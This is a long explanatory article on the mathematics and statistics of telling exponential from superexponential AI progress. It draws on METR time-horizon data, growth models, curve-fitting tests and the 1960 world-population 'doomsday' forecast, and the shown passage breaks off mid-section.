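# Can historical data distinguish superexponential from exponential growth in AI progress?

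## The growth curves and what separates them

Researchers measure AI progress by the computing power used to train models, the money AI companies spend and earn, test scores, and the length of the tasks a model can finish on its own. Many of these measures have grown exponentially, which means that they rise at a roughly constant percentage rate and each doubling takes about the same time. Some researchers think the percentage rate is itself rising, or soon will, because AI systems have begun to help build their successors. Such growth is superexponential, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

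Exponential and superexponential curves can be almost identical over a few years of past data, yet their predictions can differ by years, or without limit. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has repeatedly run into this problem. It bases part of its forecasts on the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR of the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said a serious weakness of this method is that people disagree about how superexponential the trend is, "in a way that can lead to vastly different predictions". Three months later, METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. Based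 on that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Until then, the most bullish of them had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

### Steady doublings and shrinking ones

Let A be some measure of AI capability. Exponential growth follows from the rule

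dA/dt = kA

which means that the amount A gains per unit of time is a fixed fraction k of its present size. The solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value, and A doubles every 0.69/k units of time for as long as the rule holds.

Economists loosen the rule by raising A to a power:

dA/dt = kA^r

The power r is the feedback exponent. At r = 1 the growth is exponential again. Between 0 and 1 it is faster than a straight line but slower than any exponential; r = ½, for instance, gives growth with the square of time. Above 1 the solution is

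A(t) = A₀ / (1 − t/t*)^(1/(r−1)), with t* = 1/((r−1)·k·A₀^(r−1))

As t approaches t*, the denominator shrinks to zero, and A passes every finite level before that date. This growth is called hyperbolic because the curve is a hyperbola. Growing without limit by a finite date is called finite-time blow-up, or a singularity.

The time A takes to double is proportional to 1/A^(r−1), so each doubling takes 2^(−(r−1)) times as long as the one before. The doubling time is constant at r = 1 and halves with each doubling at r = 2.

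Published forecasts have used a much milder speedup than halving each successive doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, the timelines supplement to *AI 2027*, gave 45% and 40% probability respectively to a superexponential time horizon, and in that case their model makes each doubling take 10% less time than the last. If the next doubling takes 4 months, the one after it takes 3.6, then 3.24, and the whole infinite series adds up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The exponent r satisfies 2^(−(r−1)) = 0.9, so r ≈ 1.15.

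An r slightly above 1 is therefore enough for the curve to reach infinity at a finite date, but that date is very sensitive to how far r is above 1. The time until then equals the next doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. With 5% shrinkage (r ≈ 1.07), the 40 months become 80, and with 1% they become 400, or 33 years. With no shrinkage, growth is exponential and the curve never reaches infinity.

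### How feedback raises the exponent

The usual reason for expecting r above 1 is that AI can do AI research, so more capable AI adds research labour, which speeds up further progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) retells an early version of this argument, made by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals. If AI systems supply the labour behind those doublings, each doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next one takes half as long, which corresponds to r = 2. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, with infinitely many doublings within four years.

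Research gets harder as the easy ideas are used up, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output because they duplicate one another's work. Both effects lower r. If they are strong enough to bring r to 1 or below, the feedback loop continues but the growth rate no longer rises.

It also matters how much of the research AI can take over. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, showed that a standard growth model blows up once machines do every research task. If people must still do some of the tasks, and machines are a poor substitute for them there, the human part becomes the bottleneck and growth rates do not explode. With easier substitution, automating a large enough share will do. (The original proof of that last result contained an error. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents a new one, which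 ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote.)

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, the explosion levels off at the limits of intelligence. The blow-up date, t*, is better read as the latest date by which something the equation leaves out must have taken over. But a hyperbola could fail well before that date and still have correctly described an enormous rise. In the 40-month example, A has already grown almost four-million-fold by month 36.

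### Acceleration without blow-up

In the family dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential (r > 1) reaches infinity in finite time. But the power law is only one way to model feedback, so shortening doubling times do not imply a singularity.

Ord starts from the general rule dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives

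t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral converges, its value is the time at which A becomes infinite; otherwise A remains finite at all times. Substituting kA^r gives the formula for t* above when r exceeds 1, and a divergent integral when r = 1. In *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010) trace this condition to an 1898 paper by W. F. Osgood and apply it to cracks in materials under repeated load, which also grow faster the longer they are.

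Superexponential growth asks for less. It needs only that f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, rise without bound as A grows. *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) lists this as a necessary criterion for blow-up; a sufficient one is that f keep pace with A^(1+κ) for some κ above zero. There is a gap between the two criteria, and Ord's counterexample sits in it:

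dA/dt = A·log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, but A never becomes infinite in finite time because the integral of 1/(A·log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit. The solution is the double exponential A(t) = A₀^(e^t), in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Each doubling takes less time than the one before. When A is 2^n, the next doubling takes about 1/n units of time, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time.

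The table below shows how different this would look from a hyperbola in practice, by comparing growth since month 0 on three curves. On the exponential, every doubling takes 4 months. For the other two, the units are chosen so that the first doubling takes 4 months and the second takes 3.6.

| Month | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8× | 2.9× | 2.9× |
| 12 | 8× | 10.3× | 10.4× |
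| 24 | 64× | 270× | 415× |
| 36 | 512× | 25,000× | 3.8 million× |
| 40 | 1,024× | 170,000× | infinite |

After five doublings, a 32-fold rise, the double exponential trails the hyperbola by eight days. Nobody measures AI capability that finely.

A·log A has a natural interpretation. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from one another, their total contribution is A·log A. Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to the power law because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. One could still object that it is only a mathematical curiosity. Ord partly agrees, because among smooth equations like these the range between exponential growth and blow-up is narrow. It widens a great deal only when one allows for the time each turn of the feedback loop takes.

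Suppose an index grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the index follows roughly e^(0.05t²), which eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite on every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth rates rise without bound but stay finite. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. In their models, automating all production of goods while technology advances at a steady pace produces Type I, and automating all research produces Type II.

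Evidence of acceleration therefore does not establish that growth will blow up. The integral depends on all the values A has yet to reach, so returns measured over a finite range cannot determine it. Ord would count strong measured returns as limited evidence for an explosion. A forecaster who derives a date from shortening doubling times has to assume a functional form, and the date depends mostly on that assumption.

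### Trend breaks and S-curves

Trend breaks can shorten doubling times without a feedback loop. A trend break is a date when a series changes from one steady growth rate to another, for example because companies find a new training method or source of money. A few breaks that each raise the growth rate can look like smooth acceleration.

METR's early figures could reflect either superexponential growth or a single increase in the exponential growth rate. Lifland and Jurkovic reported in April 2025 that the time horizon had doubled every 7 months over 2019–2025 as a whole, but every 3.5 months from 2024 on. They took the difference as support for superexponential growth, while noting that it rested on few data points. They also passed on a possible cause, that developers had scaled up the training of models to act as agents. That change could just as well have raised the growth rate only once.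 The doubling time would then stay at 3.5 months, whereas under superexponential growth it would keep shrinking.

A broken exponential can closely match the early part of the 40-month hyperbola. If its first two doublings take 3.8 months each and every later one takes 2.93 months, it reaches each of the first five doublings within ten days of the hyperbola. By month 40, when the hyperbola becomes infinite, the broken exponential has grown about 8,600-fold.

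An S-curve starts slowly, steepens, and then levels off at a ceiling. The standard version is logistic growth, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. While A is small compared with K, the second term hardly matters and growth is almost exponential. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, A = K/2.

A plain logistic curve never accelerates in percentage terms, although on linear axes its lower half sweeps upward much as a hyperbola does. Its growth rate falls from the start, but too slowly at first to notice. Doubling times can shorten for a while when a newer, faster-growing S-curve overtakes an older one, so that their sum speeds up before both flatten. They can also shorten when a feedback loop accelerates growth until it runs into limits. Ord sketches a path on which capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research, then superexponentially as AI takes over more of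 the work, then exponentially again at a much faster machine pace, and finally levels off. Measurements taken during the superexponential phase would show real acceleration, even though the path never reaches a singularity.

The S-curve also has defenders for the time horizon. METR had fitted S-curves to its data and put the inflection point far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) also fitted an S-curve to METR's data, as it stood in February, but put the inflection point in the past. They presented this as a sign that the exponential forecasts were fragile and said they were not making a rigorous forecast of their own.

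A logarithmic plot is the usual way to tell these cases apart. Every doubling has the same height on its vertical axis, so the steepness of a line shows the percentage growth rate.

| Curve | Doublings | Shape on a logarithmic plot |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | all equal | straight line |
| Double exponential | shorten, ever more gently | bends upward, finite at every date |
| Hyperbolic | shorten by a constant percentage | bends upward and turns vertical at t* |
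| Exponentials with a trend break | equal, then equal at a new length | two straight lines that meet at a kink |
| Logistic S-curve | lengthen, imperceptibly at first | nearly straight, then flattens towards K |

With dense, exact data, one could mostly distinguish these curves by eye. AI data series have few points and a lot of scatter, so a gradual bend is hard to distinguish from a sudden change in slope, and the shape also depends on the scale used to measure A. A straight line doesn't rule out superexponential growth either. The AI Futures Project's model assumes superexponential growth, but according to a footnote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its forecasters expect progress to look exponential until AI systems are close to fully automating coding.

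## How much data it takes to tell the curves apart

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the available data can determine its value, which requires different values to predict visibly different data. Sometimes two values predict exactly the same data, and more measurements can't distinguish them. More often, the predictions differ by less than the scatter in the measurements. Scatter usually hides acceleration in a short AI series, but the amount of data needed to detect it can be calculated.

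### A power calculation

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so the simplest test for acceleration is to fit a line that can bend and see whether the bend differs from zero. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of some measure, so that y rises by 1 with every doubling, and fit

y = a + bt + ct²

The pace at time t, in doublings per year, is b + 2ct. The curvature c is zero for an exponential and positive if doublings are getting shorter. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is roughly

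13.4·σ / (√n·T²)

for n points spread evenly over T years, each with independent scatter σ. (The 13.4 is √180. Once the fit has used up a constant and a straight line, the variance left in t² is T⁴/180.)

Suppose a new model is released every three months for three years, giving 12 points, and the pace rises from 2 doublings a year to 3. The increase in pace is 2c × 3 = 1, so c is about 0.17. If the scatter is half a doubling, about a third of the points lie more than 41% above the trend or 29% below it, and the standard error is 13.4 × 0.5 / (3.46 × 9), or about 0.22. The bend is therefore smaller than its standard error, even though the doubling time has fallen from six months to four.

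An analyst using the usual 5% test reports acceleration only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In this example that happens about 12% of the time, or 11% if the analyst has to estimate the scatter from the same 12 points. A series with no acceleration would pass the test 5% of the time, so a failure to find acceleration here is almost no evidence that it is absent.

Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect. That requires a curvature 2.8 times its standard error. With the same curvature and rate of releases, reaching that ratio takes about five years and 20 data points. By then the pace is 3.7 doublings a year and the measure has grown about 18,000-fold, so the test would be of limited use as an early warning.

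Adding years of data helps more than adding models, because the standard error falls with the square of the number of years but only with the square root of the number of models. Reaching 80% power within three years would take about 157 models, or one a week. Cleaner measurement would also give 80% power in that time if it reduced the scatter from 41% to about 10%.

### Why real series do worse

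METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the uncertainty in time horizons from the choice of tasks at often a factor of two in each direction. Read as a 95% interval, that matches the half-doubling of scatter in the example. But the formula treats every point's error as independent, and METR tests every model on the same tasks, about 230 of them in some 80 families. A task with the wrong length therefore shifts the time horizons of neighbouring models together. If half of each model's error carries over to the next, a long series gives only as much information as a third as many independent points, approximately, and the example needs more than six years of data instead of five.

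Shared errors can also make steady exponential growth look like acceleration if they grow towards the end of the series. To find a task's length, METR times people doing it, or has a researcher estimate it if nobody has completed it. According to METR's analysis, four in five timings fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and four in five estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are therefore probably shorter than recorded, which mainly affects the newest models because only they can do tasks that long. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The horizons of models released before late 2025 would barely change.

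The last few points strongly affect the estimated curvature, and they are also the most open to revision. In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can look up online changes most models' horizons by 5–10%, but it lowers that of Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model in the lead at the time, from 12 hours to just over 7. METR suspects that this drop is due to chance on a few tasks. In the 12-point example, lowering the final point by the same proportion would reduce the estimated curvature by 0.16, nearly all of it.

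Many AI charts show only models that set a record on release, which discards data and favours lucky measurements. If ten equally capable models come out in one quarter, the best score among them will on average be 1.5σ above their true level, or about three-quarters of a doubling in the example. As more companies compete, this gap grows, and the line of records bends upward even if the underlying pace stays the same. Frequent releases can also look like faster progress. To check for such effects, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, repeats its analysis on four versions of each series: the record-setters, the main numbered releases of three large developers, and two daily series, one that carries the last record forward and one that interpolates between records.

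Analysts also choose where a series starts and which curve to fit. Ge and colleagues fit an S-curve to the same kind of METR data that others extend as an exponential. Someone who tries five independent specifications, each with a 5% chance of showing a false acceleration, will find at least one 23% of the time. Real specifications overlap, so the actual risk is lower, but it's hard to say by how much.

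### Why the blow-up date is the hardest parameter

On a hyperbola C/(t*−t)^q, the growth rate at time t is q/(t*−t). The power q is 1/(r−1), where r is the feedback exponent. A large q with a distant blow-up date gives the same growth rate today as a small q with a near one, so the growth rate alone can't separate them. One also has to know how fast it is rising. If the pace goes from g₀ to g₁ over T years of data, the blow-up comes

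T·g₀ / (g₁ − g₀)

years after the last point. For a pace that rises from 2 to 3 doublings a year over three years, that is 6 years.

The 12 points determine the average pace to within about 7%, but they put the denominator, the rise in pace, at 1 doubling a year plus or minus 1.3. The blow-up is less than two years away if the rise is one standard error larger, but if it is one standard error smaller, the pace is falling and there is no blow-up.

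The table below assumes that the hyperbola from this example is the true curve. For each of several wrong dates, the other parameters are chosen to fit the three years as closely as possible.

| Blow-up, in years after the last point | Best-fitting r | Typical distance from the true curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 10% |
| 6 (the truth) | 1.08 | none |
| 20 | 1.03 | 5% |
| never (exponential) | 1 | 8% |

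A single measurement scatters by 41%. A change in the exponent can be largely offset by a change in the date, so many pairs of values fit the data almost equally well. A fitting program will return one pair, but a slightly different sample could produce a very different one.

Finance has decades of experience with this problem. The physicist Didier Sornette and his co-authors treat a stock market bubble as growth towards a finite-time singularity and try to date the crash from it. Their log-periodic power law adds oscillations that speed up as the crash approaches:

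price = A + B(t*−t)^α · [1 + C·cos(ω·log(t*−t) + φ)]

Sornette (1998), in *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions*, warned that fitting a simple power law to noisy data can be "quite degenerate", meaning that many different parameter values fit about equally well. He said that an oscillating curve is much more constrained. Sornette and Johansen (2001), in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, said that a fit can lock in on the oscillations. Even so, the predictions Sornette and Johansen defended all used data that ended within a few months of the crash.

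Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, found that the oscillations do not help enough. They called the model sloppy, meaning that some combinations of parameters strongly affect the fit and others hardly affect it. When they fitted it to the 834 days before the 1987 crash of Hong Kong's Hang Seng stock index, the fit was at least a billion times more sensitive to some combinations than to others, and the crash date was among the parameters that affected the fit least.

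They then generated 1,000 artificial series from the model and added noise like that of the real index. The average of the 1,000 estimates was correct from about 60 trading days before the crash. But a forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of the date estimated from a single series was about half the time remaining. The 95% range for the time remaining therefore runs from zero to twice the true value. This was a favourable case, because the model had generated the data and they had chosen the crash that it fits best. On real data, leaving out the oscillations made the estimated date slightly less precise.

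AI researchers have far fewer than 834 data points and no oscillations to fit. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted a curve with a singularity to METR's time horizons, and its estimated date for the singularity hardly moved from the range assumed beforehand.

### The choice of scale

Unlike money and computing power, capability scores often lack units that exist independently of any forecast. In those cases, even the shape of the trend depends on the scale used to express the score.

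*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. A model's predicted score on a benchmark is a logistic function of α(C − D), which equals 50% when capability equals difficulty.

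No amount of data can determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding the same constant to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every α while halving every C and D. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. This choice is harmless because shifting or stretching a scale can't turn a straight line into a curve. The assumption of a logistic curve matters more. It makes a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, and a curve of another shape would space the models differently.

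They also found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon tracks their capability score closely:

horizon = e^(3.69·C − 4.58)

The leading models had gained about 0.55 units of C a year, roughly along a straight line. By this formula, the same progress measured in hours is an exponential that doubles about every four months. Both descriptions are correct. Changing the scale can turn a straight line into a curve, or a curve into a straight line, even when it keeps the models in the same order. Squaring an exponential gives another exponential with half the doubling time, but taking its logarithm gives a straight line. The reciprocal of the hyperbola 1/(t*−t) is also a straight line.

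A blow-up is more robust to changes of scale than a bend is. A quantity that becomes infinite at t* also does so on any other scale that goes to infinity with it. But past data contain only finite values, so we can observe only the bend.

A claim of acceleration means little unless the unit of measurement is meaningful. Hours of human work are a better unit than points on an index, since employers pay for hours, but even METR calls human working time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for a model. A feedback model needs a more specific measure, because its A has to represent how much AI speeds up research. A steady gain in hours or index points need not be a steady gain in A.

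### Tools for comparing curves

Two curves can be compared fairly only if both are fitted to minimize the same kind of error. In 2025 a LessWrong user, Valentin2026, reported that a hyperbola with a future singularity fitted METR's time horizons better than an exponential, with a total squared error of 0.21 against 1.29. Another user, gjm, found from the code that Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, and had scored both on the horizons (*Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential*). When gjm fitted the exponential to the horizons too, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The hyperbola also did worse on the logarithmic scale, and Valentin2026 accepted the correction.

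Fitting raw horizons gives most of the weight to the latest few models, because their values are so much larger. Logarithms give equal weight to equal percentage errors, which is usually what one wants for growth. (Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to raw horizons.)

**Information criteria.** A more flexible curve never fits its own data worse, so it needs a penalty. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, are the usual ones. For a least-squares fit with p parameters,

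AIC = n·ln(mean squared error) + 2p

BIC = n·ln(mean squared error) + p·ln(n)

and the lower value wins. With 12 points, adding a curvature term pays off if it cuts the squared error by 15% under AIC or 19% under BIC. Noise alone often manages that. BIC would prefer the bent line about 18% of the time if growth were exactly exponential, and 29% of the time if the pace rose from 2 to 3 doublings a year as in the example. A bare preference for the bent line is thus weak evidence. The size of the gap matters more: a BIC difference of 6 corresponds to odds of roughly 20 to 1, if both curves seemed equally likely beforehand.

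To compute a **leave-one-out score**, the analyst removes one point, refits the curve to the rest, checks how well it predicts the missing point, and repeats this for every point. The Bayesian version adds up the log probabilities that the model gave to the missing points. These scores penalize overfitting, but most of the missing points have neighbours on both sides, where an exponential and a hyperbola nearly coincide, so curves with equal scores can still make very different forecasts. Epoch AI also drops points, but to see whether the ranking of its curves changes. It keeps any curve that beats the overall winner in at least 5% of the trials.

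**Expanding-window cross-validation** comes closer to real forecasting. One fits each curve to the early part of the series, scores its predictions of everything later, then adds the next point to the early part and repeats. Epoch AI compares eight curves this way, starting from windows of at least four or five points. Before looking at the results, it chose errors over the following six months as its main measure. But six months is short. In the 12-point example, an exponential forecast made at the end of year three would be off by half a doubling six months later, which is no more than the scatter of a single measurement. The windows also overlap, so a dozen forecasts provide far fewer than a dozen independent tests.

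**Tests for trend breaks** compare one straight line with two that meet at a kink. If outside events give the date of the kink, the test is an ordinary comparison of slopes. If the analyst searches for the date that makes the change look largest, they will find an apparent change even in a straight series, so the test needs a stricter threshold. The estimated date can also be imprecise. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* repeatedly dropped a random 20% of METR's points and located the kink again. Half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5% fell at or before the start of 2023.

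Ho and colleagues measured the rate of false alarms by simulating AI progress. They fitted two lines joined at an unknown date to each simulated series, and flagged a speed-up if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set factor. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models sped up together. On series with no speed-up, it falsely flagged one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. Detection is fast in large part because the method tolerates so many false alarms. Ho and colleagues recommend it only for identifying cases that deserve a closer look.

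### A detector that looks for the wrong thing

In July 2025, *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) reported much lower error rates for a jolt detector tested on simulated series. The paper proposes that AI capabilities are "jolting", meaning that their third derivative is positive, so progress accelerates and the acceleration itself increases.

| Noise | True jolts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
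| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

These rates do not carry over to the question of exponential or superexponential growth, because a plain exponential also has a positive third derivative. For e^(kt) it is k³e^(kt). Differentiating the feedback equation dA/dt = kA^r twice more gives

d³A/dt³ = k³·r·(2r − 1)·A^(3r−2)

which is positive whenever r is above ½. The criterion therefore separates growth faster than the square of time from growth slower than that. Even t³ passes, although its doublings keep getting longer.

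Orban concedes that a positive third derivative does not guarantee shrinking doubling times. He writes that a check of how often the detector raises false alarms on exponential and logistic series "has to be performed". His simulations of AI agents included exponential series, but he gives no separate false-alarm rate for the exponential ones.

His own formulas contain a better criterion, a dimensionless jolt defined as the third derivative times A, divided by the product of the first two derivatives. Under the feedback equation this equals 2r − 1, which is exactly 1 for every exponential and above 1 for every hyperbola. Comparing it with 1 instead of 0 would distinguish superexponential from exponential growth, but the analyst would have to estimate three derivatives from noisy data, and each differentiation magnifies the noise.

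According to the paper, the hypothesis has not yet been tested on real data. Within days, Orban wrote on his blog that METR had confirmed it, because the doubling time of METR's time horizon had dropped from seven months to four. That drop does mean faster growth, but a single trend break could equally have caused it.

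## World population and the equation that named 13 November 2026

Estimates of world population go back thousands of years, and for most of that time the percentage growth rate rose as the population did. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of these estimates and published it in *Science*. They calculated that the curve would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, so this is one of the few forecasts of infinite growth that can be checked over the full period it covered.

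### The equation of 1960

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. That assumption leads to the logistic S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought it was wrong for humans. People communicate, so they can form coalitions, and with enough cooperation humanity becomes a single player in a game against nature. More people make a stronger player, so the growth rate should rise with the population N:

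(1/N)·dN/dt = a·N^(1/q)

The solution is the hyperbola N = C/(t*−t)^q. A least-squares fit to 24 published estimates, from the time of Christ to 1958, gave

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where t is the year. They put the uncertainty at 5.5 years either way for the date and 0.009 for the exponent. The feedback exponent r is 1 + 1/q, or 2.01, so each doubling takes about half as long as the last. The typical distance between an estimate and the curve was 7%.

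The estimate had an uncertainty of 5.5 years, so it could not identify a particular day. The physicist Yakovenko writes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) that 13 November was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The three engineers had more confidence in the year. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures he could have had, would have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also noticed that the curve fails in the distant past, because it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

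According to the magazine Time, the forecast assumed a cooperative world society, an unlimited food supply and no large-scale disaster such as a nuclear war. Von Foerster and his colleagues wanted governments to hold the population steady, which would have meant cutting the average family to just over two children. They did not expect hunger to stop the growth, because technology had kept up with population for more than 100 generations. They concluded with "considerable confidence" that it would do so for at least three more.

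### Thirty years ahead of schedule

The table below compares their curve with later counts. Most are averages of published estimates that Taagepera (2014) compiled in *A world population growth model*. The 1974 figure comes from Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, and the 2023 figure is a World Bank count that Yakovenko uses. The last column shows how fast the population would have to grow to stay on the curve.

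| Year | Population (billions) | 1960 curve (billions) | Population relative to curve | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.04 | 2.81 | +8% | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.67 | 3.31 | +11% | 1.8% |
| 1974 | 4.00 | 3.56 | +12% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.44 | 4.01 | +11% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.28 | 5.10 | +3% | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.02 | 7.01 | −14% | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 6.86 | 11.2 | −39% | 6.0% |
| 2023 | 8.06 | 53.8 | −85% | 29% |

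For three decades, the forecast's only error was that it was too low. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still puts the population ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date, but only by a few percent. About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026, assuming the population had kept growing by some 70 million a year since 2023.

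The growth rate departed from the equation long before the population level did. Annual growth peaked at about 2.1% in the early 1960s, only a few years after the forecast. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives average rates of 2.0% for the 1960s, 1.9% for the 1970s and 1.8% for the 1980s. The population rose by about 45% between the 1960s and the 1980s. According to the equation, the growth rate should have risen by nearly the same proportion, but it fell by a tenth.

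The population level kept fitting the curve because it is the sum of all past growth. In the 1960s the population grew 2.0% a year while the curve rose only 1.5% to 1.8%, so the population kept moving further above the curve even after its growth rate had peaked. The two rates crossed in about 1974, when the population was 12% above the curve, and the curve took roughly another two decades to catch up. The population's shortfall did not reach twice the 7% scatter of the original fit until about 2000, more than 35 years after the growth rate had peaked.

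A slowdown shows up in growth rates earlier than in levels, but not necessarily in a statistically clear way. Kremer had data up to 1990 and found little evidence of a break at 1970 in his main regression, which gives less weight to short periods because their averages are noisier. An unweighted version did show a break. He believed the slowdown was real anyway, because he had a theory of what caused it.

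### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer replaced the game against nature with an economic model in which p people with technology A produce A·p^α on a fixed amount of land. Because α is below 1, each extra person adds less output than the one before. If income per person rises above the level that keeps the population constant, the population grows until income returns to that level. Better technology therefore increases the population but leaves income per person unchanged, and p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).

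More people also produce better technology. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. The growth rate of technology is therefore g·p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two steps gives

(1/p)·dp/dt = g·p/(1−α)

This is the feedback equation with r = 2, almost exactly what von Foerster and his colleagues had found by curve fitting.

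Kremer tested it on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. If technology advanced independently of population, a regression of growth rates on population should give a slope of zero. He found a slope of about half a percentage point per billion people, with an intercept close to zero, as the model predicts. Three other sets of historical estimates also gave positive slopes. Random errors in the old estimates should push the slope down, since recording a population as too low makes the growth that follows look too high. When he let the exponent vary, his estimates of r ranged widely, from 1.9 to 2.4, but all were far above 1. They depended on the weighting and on whether the data stopped in 1960 or 1990.

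A population series alone can't show which feedback is at work. Kremer worked out that the same population curve could arise if technology grew faster simply because there was more of it, with population playing no part. He used evidence from outside the series to rule this out. If that explanation were right, the doubling of technology since the Second World War would have made technological growth eight times as fast, which did not happen.

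His other evidence compares regions that had no contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice sheets raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If larger populations invent more, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have been technologically ahead when Europeans reached the other three. The Old World was indeed the most advanced, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, then Australia, and finally Tasmania, which lacked even boomerangs and a way to make fire. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. Adding Flinders Island, near Tasmania, where people died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off, lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

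Kremer also predicted population densities, after choosing g/(1−α) to match the Old World:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model gets Australia and Tasmania about right, but its estimate for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. Matching the Old World also required feedback about six times as strong as in the historical regressions. Kremer attributed part of the mismatch to poor data and differences in land quality. The comparison also covers only five regions, which differed in more than size, for example in which plants and animals people could domesticate. It is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its strength.

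### How the loop broke

In the simple version of the model, population responds instantly to better technology. In Kremer's fuller version the response takes time, so population growth eventually stops accelerating. Technology improves faster and faster until population cannot grow quickly enough to hold income per person down. As incomes rise, parents tend to have fewer children, a shift that demographers call the demographic transition. The explanations Kremer cites include higher wages, which make the time spent raising a child more expensive, and longer education. Population growth then slows while technology keeps advancing.

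The feedback between population and ideas ended because more ideas no longer led to more people, although more people still produced more ideas. World output could keep accelerating for a time, since each person now produced more. Ending the feedback did not require famine or crowding. Von Foerster and his colleagues had thought that a deliberate control mechanism would have to bring birth rates down, but in most countries prosperity accounted for much of the decline.

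Kremer explained the break in hindsight. He was writing three decades after the peak, and he built falling fertility into his model because surveys had already found it. The population estimates up to 1960 contained almost no sign of the break, because too few people had yet become rich.

### A date that moves with the sample

Several researchers have refitted the curve since 1960. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, fits three hyperbolas to successive periods of history, with gaps between them. The dates in his rows follow from his parameters.

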